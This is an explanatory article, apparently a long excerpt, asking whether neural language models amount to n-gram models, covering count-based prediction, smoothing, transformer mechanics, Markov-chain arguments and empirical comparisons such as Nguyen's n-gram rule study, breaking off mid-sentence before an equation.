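# Are neural networks equivalent to n-gram models?

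## What are n-gram models and neural language models?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" or "clear" a high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one. Speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on such probabilities. For decades, engineers calculated them by counting how often short sequences of words occur in a large body of text. A model built this way is called an n-gram model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead use neural networks, which compute the probabilities from billions of learned numbers. Many people describe these networks as larger n-gram models.

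Both kinds of model read and predict text in units called tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The tokens before the predicted one are its context. The examples below mostly treat whole words as tokens to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Prediction by counting

The obvious way to estimate what follows a context is to find every place where that context occurs in the training text and count what came next. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, explain, this fails for contexts of any length, because people constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Even the whole web is too small. An n-gram model therefore ignores everything except the last n−1 tokens. A bigram model (n = 2) keeps one token of context, a trigram model keeps two, and a 5-gram model keeps four. With w_t for the token at position t, the estimate is:

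P(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}) ≈ count(w_{t−n+1} … w_t) / count(w_{t−n+1} … w_{t−1})

The denominator is the number of times the shortened context occurs in the training text, and the numerator is the number of times it occurs with w_t directly after it. An n-gram model is a Markov chain of order n−1, which is a process in which the next symbol depends only on the last n−1 symbols.

Jurafsky and Martin work the formula on a training text of three sentences:

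- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

They also count the start and end of each sentence as tokens. Two of the three sentences start with "I", so a bigram model gives "I" a probability of 2/3 at the start of a sentence. The word "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I" and "do" 1/3. "Sam" follows "am" half the time, and the sentence ends after "Sam" half the time. The probability of the sentence "I am Sam" is the product, 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9.

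The same arithmetic gives "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" a probability of 1/18. That sentence is not in the training text, but every adjacent pair of words in it is. So even plain counting gives a nonzero probability to some new sentences, those made of overlapping pieces of old ones.

A trigram model cannot predict the next word after "I like", because the pair never occurs in the three sentences. Both counts are zero, so the fraction is 0/0. A related problem arises when the context is familiar but the continuation is new. "I" occurs three times in the sentences, but never before "like", so the bigram model gives "like" a probability of zero after "I", and any sentence containing "I like" also gets a probability of zero.

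Longer contexts make both problems worse. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows some 844 million different pairs and about 7 × 10^17 different four-word sequences, so almost none of these can occur in the text. After "It cannot be", a 4-gram model built from Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, and when Jurafsky and Martin generated random sentences from it, one of them reproduced a run of words from *King John*. Short contexts produce incoherent output, but lengthening them makes the model start to copy its training text.

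### Backoff and smoothing

Practical n-gram models always modified the bare fraction with backoff and smoothing, which give usable probabilities when a context is rare or unseen. Backoff shortens the context until some counts exist. For example, if "I like" has no counts, the model drops "I" and uses the counts for "like", which occurs once, before "green". Smoothing takes a little probability from sequences that occur in the training text and gives it to sequences that do not.

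Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, has an example that shows why both are useful. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text, never before "Tuesday", and once in "party on Stan Chen's birthday". The bare fraction gives "Tuesday" zero, which is plainly too low, and "Stan" 1/20, which is far too high. Slava Katz's method of 1987 corrects both. If a sequence occurs in the training text, the model uses a reduced count of it. If it does not, the model backs off:

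P(word | context) = α × P(word | context without its first token)

where α is whatever number makes all the probabilities after that context add up to 1.

A formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives the size of the reduction. A sequence that occurs r times counts as if it had occurred (r+1) × n_{r+1} / n_r times, where n_r is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times. If 1,000 sequences occur once and 300 occur twice, a sequence that occurs once counts as if it had occurred 2 × 300 / 1,000 = 0.6 times. The probability this frees for unseen sequences equals the share of the text made up of sequences that occur once.

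A cruder method, which Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) named "stupid backoff" in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, worked well on very large collections of text. (The "large language models" in the title were n-gram models.) Stupid backoff doesn't adjust the counts, and it multiplies the result by 0.4 each time it shortens the context. On the three-sentence text, "green" after "I like" scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. "Ham" needs two steps back, to its plain frequency in the text, and scores about 0.01. The scores no longer add up to 1, so they are not probabilities, but they still rank the candidates.

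Backing off to plain word frequencies can give misleading probabilities. "Francisco" is common in American newspapers, so a model that backs off this way gives it a fairly high probability after any unfamiliar context, even though it occurs almost only after "San". Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney introduced in 1995, instead bases the fallback probability on how many different words a word follows. "Francisco" then gets a low probability after "on", while "Tuesday", which follows many different words, gets a high one even if "on Tuesday" never occurs in the training text. Chen and Goodman (1998) compared the main smoothing methods across many sizes and kinds of text in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, and their own variant of Kneser-Ney performed best.

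All of these methods still work from counts of exact strings. They don't represent the similarity between "Monday" and "Tuesday", so examples of "party on Monday" provide no specific evidence for "party on Tuesday". Some n-gram models did sort similar words into classes and pool their counts, and Goodman measured gains from this, but the sorting was an extra step added to the counting.

### From Markov to the web

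The mathematics of n-gram models is more than a century old. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and computed how well the previous one or two letters predicted the next. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used the same idea to generate imitation English. Letters drawn at random with equal probability gave strings like "RXKHRJFFJUJ", while letters drawn using the frequencies of letter pairs gave "DEAMY" and "ILONASIVE", which look pronounceable. He did the same with words. From 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that no such process could fully model what people know about grammar, and many linguists then ignored statistical models for decades. Engineers revived them in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently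 built speech recognisers around n-grams.

By the 2000s the tables had grown to the scale of the web. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, announced that Google would release counts from just over a trillion words of web pages, including all 1,176,470,663 five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times. For example, "serve as the initial" has a count of 5,331, "serve as the inspiration" 1,390, and the misspelt "serve as the indispensible" 40, the minimum for inclusion. The vocabulary had 13.6 million distinct words, enough for more than 10^35 five-word sequences, so even a trillion words of text left nearly all possible sequences without a count. As late as 2013, *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* took 5-gram models with Katz and Kneser-Ney smoothing as its baselines because they were still the most widely used.

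### How a transformer computes a prediction

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in a context and returns a next-token distribution, a probability for every possible next token. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) imagine a model that, after "So long and thanks for", gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

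A neural language model first splits the text into tokens. Common English words are usually single tokens, while rarer and foreign words are split into several. The German "Energieinhalt", for example, becomes three. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned for that token, and adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer, each embedding had 512 numbers. An embedding is one kind of representation, which is any set of numbers a network uses to encode a token, a context or a feature of either.

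At this point the representation of "it" is the same in every sentence, apart from its position. Attention makes it depend on the context. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, set out how it works. The head multiplies the representation at each position by three learned grids of numbers (matrices), which yields three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, it compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own:

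score = (query · key) / √(length of the key)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, so the score is high when the lists match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

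"The chicken didn't cross the road because it" could continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide", depending on whether "it" is the chicken or the road. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the position of "it" puts high weights on both "chicken" and "road", so its new representation draws on both. A 5-gram model would use only the previous four words, "the road because it", which don't include "chicken".

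A transformer runs several attention heads in parallel (the original had eight), each with its own matrices, and adds their combined output to the representation at that position. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the representation by a matrix, sets every negative number to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the representation it received. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer together make up a block, and models stack 12 to 96 or more blocks. After the last block, another matrix converts the final position's representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into the next-token distribution.

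Softmax never returns exactly zero, so the network gives every token some probability after every context. It also computes these probabilities in the same way whether or not the context occurred in the training text, so it needs no backoff rule for an unseen context such as "I like". Only experiments can show whether the probabilities for unseen contexts are any good.

All the numbers in the embeddings and matrices are parameters, and they start out random. The training program runs the network on real text and compares each prediction with the token that came next. It then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction, a procedure called gradient descent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

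### Loss and perplexity

Gradient descent reduces a model's loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. Jurafsky and Martin use a toy language with three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a loss of −ln(1/3), about 1.10, on every word. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a loss of 0.22 on each "red" and 2.30 on "blue", so its average loss is 0.64, lower than the first model's 1.10.

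Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which puts the same measure on a more intuitive scale. The model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity of 3, as if choosing among three equally likely words, and the other has a perplexity of 1.89. A model that gave "blue" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss however well it predicted "red", which is another reason n-gram models need smoothing.

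A model could score well on its training text by storing it, so researchers compute these measures on held-out data, which is text kept out of training. This tests generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin report results for n-gram models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. A model using only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, a bigram model 170 and a trigram model 109. Goodman tested models up to 20-grams, with as many as 284 million words of training text, and found that performance had levelled off by 5- to 7-grams. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so the perplexity of an n-gram model over words cannot be compared with that of a transformer over word pieces.

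### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token over a large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if lists of questions are common in its training text. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into three parts. Instruction tuning trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with good responses. Preference alignment makes the kinds of response that people prefer more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

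A pretrained network and an n-gram model both estimate what comes next in ordinary text, so one can compare their probabilities. After post-training, the network's probabilities describe what an assistant should write, which counts over web pages do not estimate.

### Same task, different machinery

A pretrained transformer and an n-gram model can do the same task. Both can be trained on the same text to predict the next token, and both can be tested on the same held-out data.

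N-gram models and neural language models differ in how they store and compute their predictions. A basic n-gram model is a lookup table with a separate, independent entry for each possible context. One more occurrence of "party on Monday" changes only the entry for "party on". Backoff and smoothing make the entries slightly less independent, because contexts that end in the same words then share a fallback. The number of possible entries also multiplies with each token of added context, which is why the tables stopped at around five tokens, while transformers now accept contexts of hundreds of thousands.

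A transformer uses the same parameters to make predictions after every context, rather than storing a separate entry for each one, such as "party on". A training step on one sentence can therefore shift the probabilities after contexts that share no words with it. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar representations, an idea that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built into a neural language model in 2003. What the network learns about "Monday" can therefore carry over to "Tuesday" without a separate step to sort words into classes.

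## In what sense could a neural network be an n-gram model?

The best-known comparisons between large language models and n-gram models come from specialists. Some of these specialists mean that both kinds of model predict the next token from a limited number of earlier ones. Others mean that both recombine text people have already written, or that both handle words without understanding their meaning. Few claim that a transformer keeps a table of counts. These are different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

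### Who makes the comparison

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) called large language models "n-gram models on steroids". He explains in a footnote that developers train them to predict the nth token from the n−1 tokens before it, so GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. By this definition, any program that predicts the next token from the last 3,000 is a 3,001-gram model, even if it doesn't use counts to make its predictions.

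Kambhampati also makes a larger claim, that language models are good at "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model on his account rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it cannot guarantee an exact copy even of a text in its training data. Rebuilding text this way also lets it produce new combinations, some of them useful ideas and some false. He concludes that the models can suggest plans but cannot reason their way to correct ones, and that a separate program should check their suggestions. The footnote about 3,001-grams cannot support this conclusion, because it concerns only how much text goes into a prediction. The support comes from experiments in which GPT-4 did far worse on planning problems after his group disguised the names of the objects and actions.

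The phrase "stochastic parrot" is better known. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as any system trained to predict strings of text, which covers both n-gram models and transformers. The paper says these systems differ in the size of their training data and in how much of the world they can affect, but this comparison leaves out the difference between an n-gram model's separate table entries and a transformer's shared parameters. The paper describes a parrot as a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed". This fits an n-gram model rather well, since it can produce "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" by joining sequences from its training text.

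The passage around that definition, however, is mostly about meaning. According to it, a model's text is not based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. In a line-by-line reading, *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) points out that these statements are about what the text is based on, not the whole system that produces it. A program could lack any intention to communicate and still compute its output in ways no n-gram model could. Whether a network contains a model of the world is a separate question that researchers can investigate by experiment.

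Two of the paper's four authors returned to the subject in 2026. Margaret Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, writes that the framing is about a logical error. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they infer that a fluent model is intelligent. Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes large language models as systems that model the distribution of word forms and repeatedly output likely next words. She offers this as an alternative explanation for good test scores that people take as evidence of reasoning. Mitchell's point is about an inference readers make, so it would hold whatever went on inside the network. Bender's description fits every model trained only on text, including one that had learned the rules of arithmetic from it.

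In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, a set of notes he began in 2023 and still revises, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) states that large language models are finite-order Markov models, because their design fixes a maximum context length. As far as he knows, no earlier Markov model of text came close to what they do, so he wants to know why this kind works.

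Shalizi also promotes the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik's idea that a large language model is a "cultural technology", closer to a library catalogue than to a mind. Prompting a model resembles searching a library for passages close to the prompt and then sampling from what follows them, although the model generates new text rather than copying the passages. Gopnik, Shalizi, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans set out this view in the journal *Science* in 2025. In his commentary on that article, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi says that the argument does not depend on the models being Markov chains, or even neural networks. He adds, speaking for himself, that they are not reasoning or planning systems. The resemblance to a catalogue does not prove this claim about what the models can do.

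### Four readings

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the parrot claim keeps coming back because nobody defined it clearly, so that it is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others. The claim that language models are n-gram models has the same problem. It can mean at least four things:

- On the formal reading, a language model is, as a mathematical object, a Markov chain of finite order.
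- On the behavioural reading, its predictions match those of n-gram statistics.
- On the mechanistic reading, it computes its predictions by storing n-gram statistics and looking them up.
- On the generalisation reading, it can do no more on unseen inputs than recombine sequences it has seen.

The most common mistake is to argue for the formal reading and then conclude that the generalisation reading is true. An ordinary multiplication program can read "17 × 23 =" and print "391". If it accepts at most 100 characters, each character it prints depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text, so it is a Markov chain of finite order. Yet it also gives the right answer for products that nobody has ever written down. A program that can read only a limited amount of text can therefore still handle new text well.

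Matching predictions don't show that two models work the same way either, because any two good predictors of the same text must largely agree. The compression algorithm Lempel-Ziv, for example, reads through a text and builds a dictionary, at each step adding the shortest sequence that is not there yet, so it splits "abababa" into "a", "b", "ab" and "aba". It can also be used to predict text, by treating continuations that take fewer extra bits to encode as more probable. Given enough text, its loss gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible for a very wide class of sources. A neural network that had learned one of those sources perfectly would make the same predictions without containing a dictionary.

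Shalizi would like someone to give Lempel-Ziv as much memory as a large language model uses for its parameters, build its dictionary from the same training text, and put the result into a chatbot. He expected its perplexity to be comparable to the network's, unless even the web is too small for the guarantee to take effect, and thought it would be more interesting to compare the two in other respects. By 2025 he also allowed that such schemes might do worse, and expected that how they failed would be instructive.

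Either the mechanistic reading or the generalisation reading could also be true of a network without the other. A network might store many n-gram statistics and use some other method where they run out, so finding the statistics would not show that the other method was absent. Nor does failure on unfamiliar inputs show that a network looks up counts. GPT-4's trouble with disguised planning problems is evidence that it depended on familiar names, but this might be because it was recalling similar plans or because it had learned a procedure that worked only with familiar names.

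People who call a model "just" a lookup table or "just" autocomplete usually want to conclude that it cannot, for example, learn a general rule or represent a situation. The training task alone does not show whether it can. Gradient descent adjusts a model to lower its loss, and on text full of sums, a method that adds correctly lowers the loss further than a list of remembered answers does. Researchers have to check whether training produces such a method in a given case.

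### A fixed window makes a Markov chain

Formally, a trained transformer with a context window of k tokens is a Markov chain of order k, which can be shown without an experiment. Its parameters no longer change, so its next-token distribution is a fixed function of the tokens in the window. As the model generates text, each new token pushes the oldest one out of a full window. With a window of three tokens, "the cat sat" followed by "on" becomes "cat sat on", and the distribution of the next token depends only on those three tokens.

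A fact that has left the context window cannot influence the next token unless something still in the window repeats or reflects it. Kambhampati puts GPT-3.5's window at about 3,000 tokens, so this applies to anything further back than that.

If a model went on writing forever, the prompt would, in the very long run, make no difference to the kind of text that came out. Because softmax never returns zero, the chain can get from any full window to any other in k steps, by drawing the second window's tokens in order. By a standard theorem, such a chain has exactly one invariant distribution, a set of probabilities over windows that stays the same from each step to the next, and it approaches that distribution from every starting point. Shalizi suspected as much in 2023, and cites a proof that Zekri and colleagues gave in 2024.

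We are unlikely to see this happen in practice. As Shalizi notes, the approach may be far too slow to matter, and a chatbot normally stops at the end of its answer. Many programs also discard the least probable tokens before drawing one, so some windows may be unreachable and the argument above no longer applies. If a program always takes the single most probable token, the run must eventually return to an earlier window, because the number of windows is finite, and from then on it repeats forever.

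All this depends on the model having a fixed window. Recurrent neural networks, which dominated neural language modelling before transformers, don't have one. They update a list of numbers after every token and carry it forward, so a token from any distance back can still affect the output. The formal reading, as a statement about finite order, is therefore true of transformers with a fixed window but not of neural networks in general.

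Conversely, transformers can represent any n-gram model exactly, as Anej Svete and Ryan Cotterell proved in 2024. For example, a transformer can implement a trigram model by using one attention head to copy the current token and another to copy the token before it. The feed-forward layer has one unit for every possible pair of tokens, and only the unit for the current pair switches on. For each pair, the final matrix stores the logarithm of every next-token probability, and softmax turns the logarithms back into probabilities. If "am" has a probability of 2/3 and "do" 1/3, the stored scores are −0.41 and −1.10, and softmax returns 2/3 and 1/3.

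Each head in this construction must put all its weight on one position. Ordinary softmax attention can only approximate this, so the proof uses idealised forms of attention. The construction also needs a unit for every context, which makes the network as large as the full table. The construction shows that a transformer can be an n-gram model, but gives no reason to think that training produces one.

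A transformer with a window of 3,000 tokens and a 3,001-gram model are both Markov chains of order 3,000. So is every other rule that assigns a next-token distribution to each window of 3,000 tokens, including rules that multiply, parse or translate. N-gram models, in the usual sense of the term, differ from the rest of this class in that their probabilities come from counts.

### The size of the table

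A literal n-gram table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 probabilities for each of the 50,000^k possible contexts of k tokens.

| Tokens of context | Possible contexts | Probabilities in a full table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^18 | about 3 × 10^23 |
| 3,000 | about 10^14,097 | about 10^14,102 |

GPT-3, the largest model of 2020 that was not split into separately activated parts, had 175 billion parameters. That many numbers could hold about 70 full bigram tables, but a full trigram table would need about 700 times as many. No physical device could store a full table for 3,000 tokens of context.

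A practical n-gram model stores only the sequences that occur in its training text, not a full table. The number of distinct sequences of any one length can't exceed the number of tokens in the text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so an n-gram model built from the same text would have entries for at most about 15 trillion of the roughly 10^14,097 possible contexts of 3,000 tokens. Almost all prompts of that length with an entry would be copies of passages in the training text. For other prompts, a count-based model would have to back off to much shorter contexts.

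Even the sequences that do occur are too many for the network to store in full. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens of text per parameter, and a parameter usually takes up 16 bits, roughly enough to store one token. Text is predictable, so it can be compressed, but not nearly enough to fit it all in the parameters. Shalizi notes that large language models sometimes memorise particular passages exactly, but lack the capacity to memorise their entire training text.

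These numbers rule out a separate entry for every context, but a network could still store a smaller set of frequent short sequences and use something like backoff for the rest. Practical n-gram models work this way, and only measurements inside a network can show whether it does too.

A more generous version of the comparison is that a large language model is a 3,001-gram model with unusually good smoothing. Shalizi comes close to this when he describes the network as performing a complicated, implicit kind of smoothing across contexts. The description is defensible, but "smoothing" then covers nearly everything of interest about the network. Katz's method and Kneser-Ney smoothing are short, fixed recipes, while the network has to determine which of 10^14,097 contexts resemble one another, and in what respects. If any rule for doing that counts as smoothing, then any predictor with a window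 counts as a smoothed n-gram model.

### The even process

A finite window has a limitation that training cannot remove. Shalizi illustrates it with a source of 0s and 1s called the even process, which has two states, A and B. In state A, the source is equally likely to emit 0 and stay in A or emit 1 and move to B. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The number of 1s between two 0s is therefore always even. For example, the source can produce 0110011110 but never 010.

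Predicting this source takes one bit of memory, updated after each symbol, that records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1, and if it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely.

A predictor with a window of k symbols does just as well whenever there is a 0 in the window, because it can count the 1s after it. It fails when the window contains only 1s, because the last 0 came before the window. Given only a window of ten 1s, the source is in state A with probability 2/3 and in state B with probability 1/3, so the best estimate of the probability of another 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. The correct probability is always either 1/2 or 1.

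For typical output from the source, the failure hardly matters. A window of ten symbols contains only 1s with probability 1/32, and a window of twenty with probability 1/1,024. For a window of 3,000, the probability is less than 10^−451. Measurements of average loss would show no difference between the long window and the perfect predictor. The failure appears only when someone deliberately supplies a run of 1s longer than the window.

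The table has a different drawback, which is the number of entries it needs. The source can produce 232 of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols, and a count-based model needs an entry for each of those 232. With a window of twenty, it needs 28,656. All but one of these entries contain one of the same two predictions, "certainly 1" or "half and half". The two-state description replaces all the entries, whereas the count-based model has to estimate each one from its own examples.

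Shalizi concludes that larger machines with more data would keep adding longer and longer contexts, each with its own special rule, and never switch to the two-state description. That is right for a table of counts, but it seems too strong for a transformer. A network applies the same parameters to every context, so it could in principle learn to work out whether a run's length is odd or even instead of listing the cases. Like any function of its window, it would still fail on a run longer than the window. Shalizi says he has no idea what the example implies in practice.

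### Memory in the text

A model that generates text can get around the limit because its output becomes part of its context. Suppose it writes the current state after every symbol, so that its output begins 0A 1B 1A 0A 1B 1A, and treat each symbol and its letter as a single token. A token ending in A is followed by 0A or 1B with equal probability, and 1B is always followed by 1A. The model now needs only one token of context, so it is a Markov chain of order 1, and deleting the letters from its output leaves a perfect even process. No Markov chain of finite order could generate that process without the letters.

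Many current chatbots write long intermediate text before they answer, and this text can serve the same purpose. A running total or a list of remaining steps records state that later predictions can use. A window of 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 47,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. That is more than enough for the even process, and for a counter that goes far higher than a person would need. But this memory is finite, and the model has to copy forward any information it still needs before the tokens holding it drop out of the window.

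Such notes help only if the model writes down the right things and uses them correctly. The mathematics shows that a method exists, but not whether training finds it. The method is also unavailable when a model must predict someone else's text and cannot insert its own notes. Some programs let a model save notes to a file and read them back later. The text such a system produces can depend on something that left the window long ago, so the system as a whole is no longer a Markov chain of order k, even though the network inside it is unchanged.

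### Every finite computer is a table

The formal reading applies to every computer ever built, not just to language models. A computer's next state depends on the current contents of its memory and any input it receives. Because the memory is finite, it has a finite number of possible contents, and someone with unlimited paper could write out an equivalent finite table with one row for each combination of contents and input. A device with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states.

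A table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10^19 entries. A pocket calculator can get the same answers from a short procedure. The difference matters to anyone who relies on them, because a misprint in the table spoils one product, while a mistake in the procedure's rule for carrying digits spoils many. Someone could also fill in half the table without knowing the other half, but a correctly programmed procedure gives all the products.

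In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary table of this kind to argue against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. He imagined programmers who list every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation from the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. The machine would pass any test of conversation that fits within that length, but it would only be searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

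Nobody could build Block's machine, but his argument required only that it be logically possible. An actual language model with a few hundred billion parameters cannot contain a list like Block's, or the table of 10^14,097 contexts, so it must produce its answers in some more compact way. Compactness alone does not make the network intelligent, since a crude summary of the list could also be compact.

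## How often does a language model predict what counts from its training text would predict?

Researchers test the behavioural reading, that a language model's predictions match n-gram statistics, by comparing the model's probabilities with those from a set of counts in the same contexts. The level of agreement depends on which counts they use and whether they choose them before or after seeing the model's predictions. In one experiment, a small transformer and a fixed n-gram model with backoff had the same most probable next token about 57% of the time. The figure rose to 78% when the researcher could choose a different n-gram rule for each token after seeing the transformer's prediction.

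### Keep, drop or wildcard

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, obtained both figures with an extended kind of n-gram rule. An ordinary n-gram model matches the last few tokens exactly. Nguyen's rules can also drop a token or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token.

Suppose the context ends in "saw the tired dog" and the rule is keep, drop, wildcard, keep. The rule keeps "saw", drops "the", puts a wildcard (*) in place of "tired" and keeps "dog", which leaves "saw * dog". The probability of a next token t is then:

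P(t) = count(saw * dog t) / count(saw * dog *)

Suppose the training text contains 50 places where "saw", any one token and "dog" are followed by another token. If that next token is "run" in 10 of them, the rule gives "run" a probability of 0.2. The places might include both "saw the dog" and "saw a dog", so the rule combines counts from contexts that an ordinary 4-gram model treats as unrelated. Replacing a token with a wildcard keeps its position in the pattern, while dropping it makes its neighbors adjacent. If the rule had dropped both middle tokens, it would have searched for "saw dog", which hardly anyone writes.

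The three operations loosely imitate attention. An attention head can use a token, ignore it, or treat it the same as many other tokens that could replace it. With up to seven tokens of context, there are several hundred different rules.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4 that contains about 480 million tokens. At each of the roughly 22,000 tokens in 100 held-out stories, he computed every rule's next-token distribution from the training stories and selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the transformer's. He measured distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. If the transformer gives "play" 0.6 and "run" 0.4, and a rule gives "play" 0.5, "run" 0.3 and "climb" 0.2, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for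 identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

The table shows how often the selected rule and the transformer had the same most probable token.

| Source of the prediction | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule of any kind | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
| Best rule without wildcards | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
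| Best suffix rule (an unbroken run of the latest tokens) | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Backoff | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

In one held-out story, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb". The transformer and the closest rule both ranked "play" first. The rule searched for a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". The wildcard replaced Roxy's name, which makes sense because what children in such stories love to do hardly depends on their names.

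### Choosing the rule afterwards

Nguyen's procedure requires the transformer's own prediction to select a rule from several hundred that often disagree with one another. The 78% therefore does not mean that some n-gram model reproduces 78% of the transformer's top choices, and Nguyen did not build such a model.

The last two rows of the table show roughly how much this helps. Both use ordinary counts of the latest tokens. Backoff always uses the longest run, up to the limit, that occurs in the training text. The best suffix rule uses whichever length gives the prediction closest to the transformer's. With seven tokens of context, choosing the length in hindsight raises agreement by 8.9 percentage points. The backoff figure is the better test of the behavioural reading, because backoff makes its prediction before it is compared with the transformer.

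The choice of rule can also hide the hard part of a prediction. In the context "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are". A rule that keeps only "cabinet" will favour "is", and a rule that keeps only "keys" will favour "are". If the transformer predicts "are", the procedure will probably select a rule that keeps "keys" and count an agreement. But predicting "are" reliably in such sentences requires a way to identify "keys" as the subject, which the counts for "keys" don't provide.

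Nguyen calls his rules a description of the transformer, not an explanation. For each prediction, he finds a rule that approximates it after the fact. An explanation would include reasons why a particular rule applies, so that one could tell in advance which rule the transformer will follow and when. He leaves that for future work.

A large enough set of rules can guarantee agreement on the top choice. Nguyen gives the extreme case of a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, each giving its own word a probability of 1. Some rule in that set would always match the transformer's top choice, but it would match the full distribution poorly whenever the transformer considered several words plausible. His own rules match the full distribution better, and the longer ones capture more of what the transformer predicts. The average distance to the best rule fell from 0.738 with one token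 of context to 0.274 with seven. Even at 0.274, more than a quarter of the probability would have to move to other tokens to make the two distributions identical. For backoff, the distance was 0.466.

The fit varied between contexts. Nguyen trained the same model five times, with the stories in a different order each time, and looked at about 6,000 contexts of seven tokens. When a context was very common in the training text, the models' predictions were close to the plain counts for it, as expected, since training pushes predictions toward those counts. For rarer contexts, some suffix rule usually fitted the five models well if they agreed with one another, often a rule that used only part of the context, but no single rule could fit them all where they disagreed. A lot of what the small transformer had learned reliably about short contexts was therefore close to some n-gram statistic.

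For Wikipedia, Nguyen used a larger transformer, with 1.4 billion parameters and 4.4 billion tokens of training text. The best rule matched the transformer's top prediction 68% of the time when he selected rules by the largest difference on any single token, and 65% when he used the same distance as for the stories. Backoff, a fixed count-based model, matched it 44% of the time with either four or seven tokens of context.

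### What the 98% figure measures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a higher number: three simple properties of a word explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that language models give to words. People could easily read this as saying that language models are 98% n-gram model.

The researchers tested 1,418 model instances, most of them snapshots of the same networks at different points in training. The networks had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The test consisted of words in ordinary English sentences from the web, none of which were in the training data. For each snapshot, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

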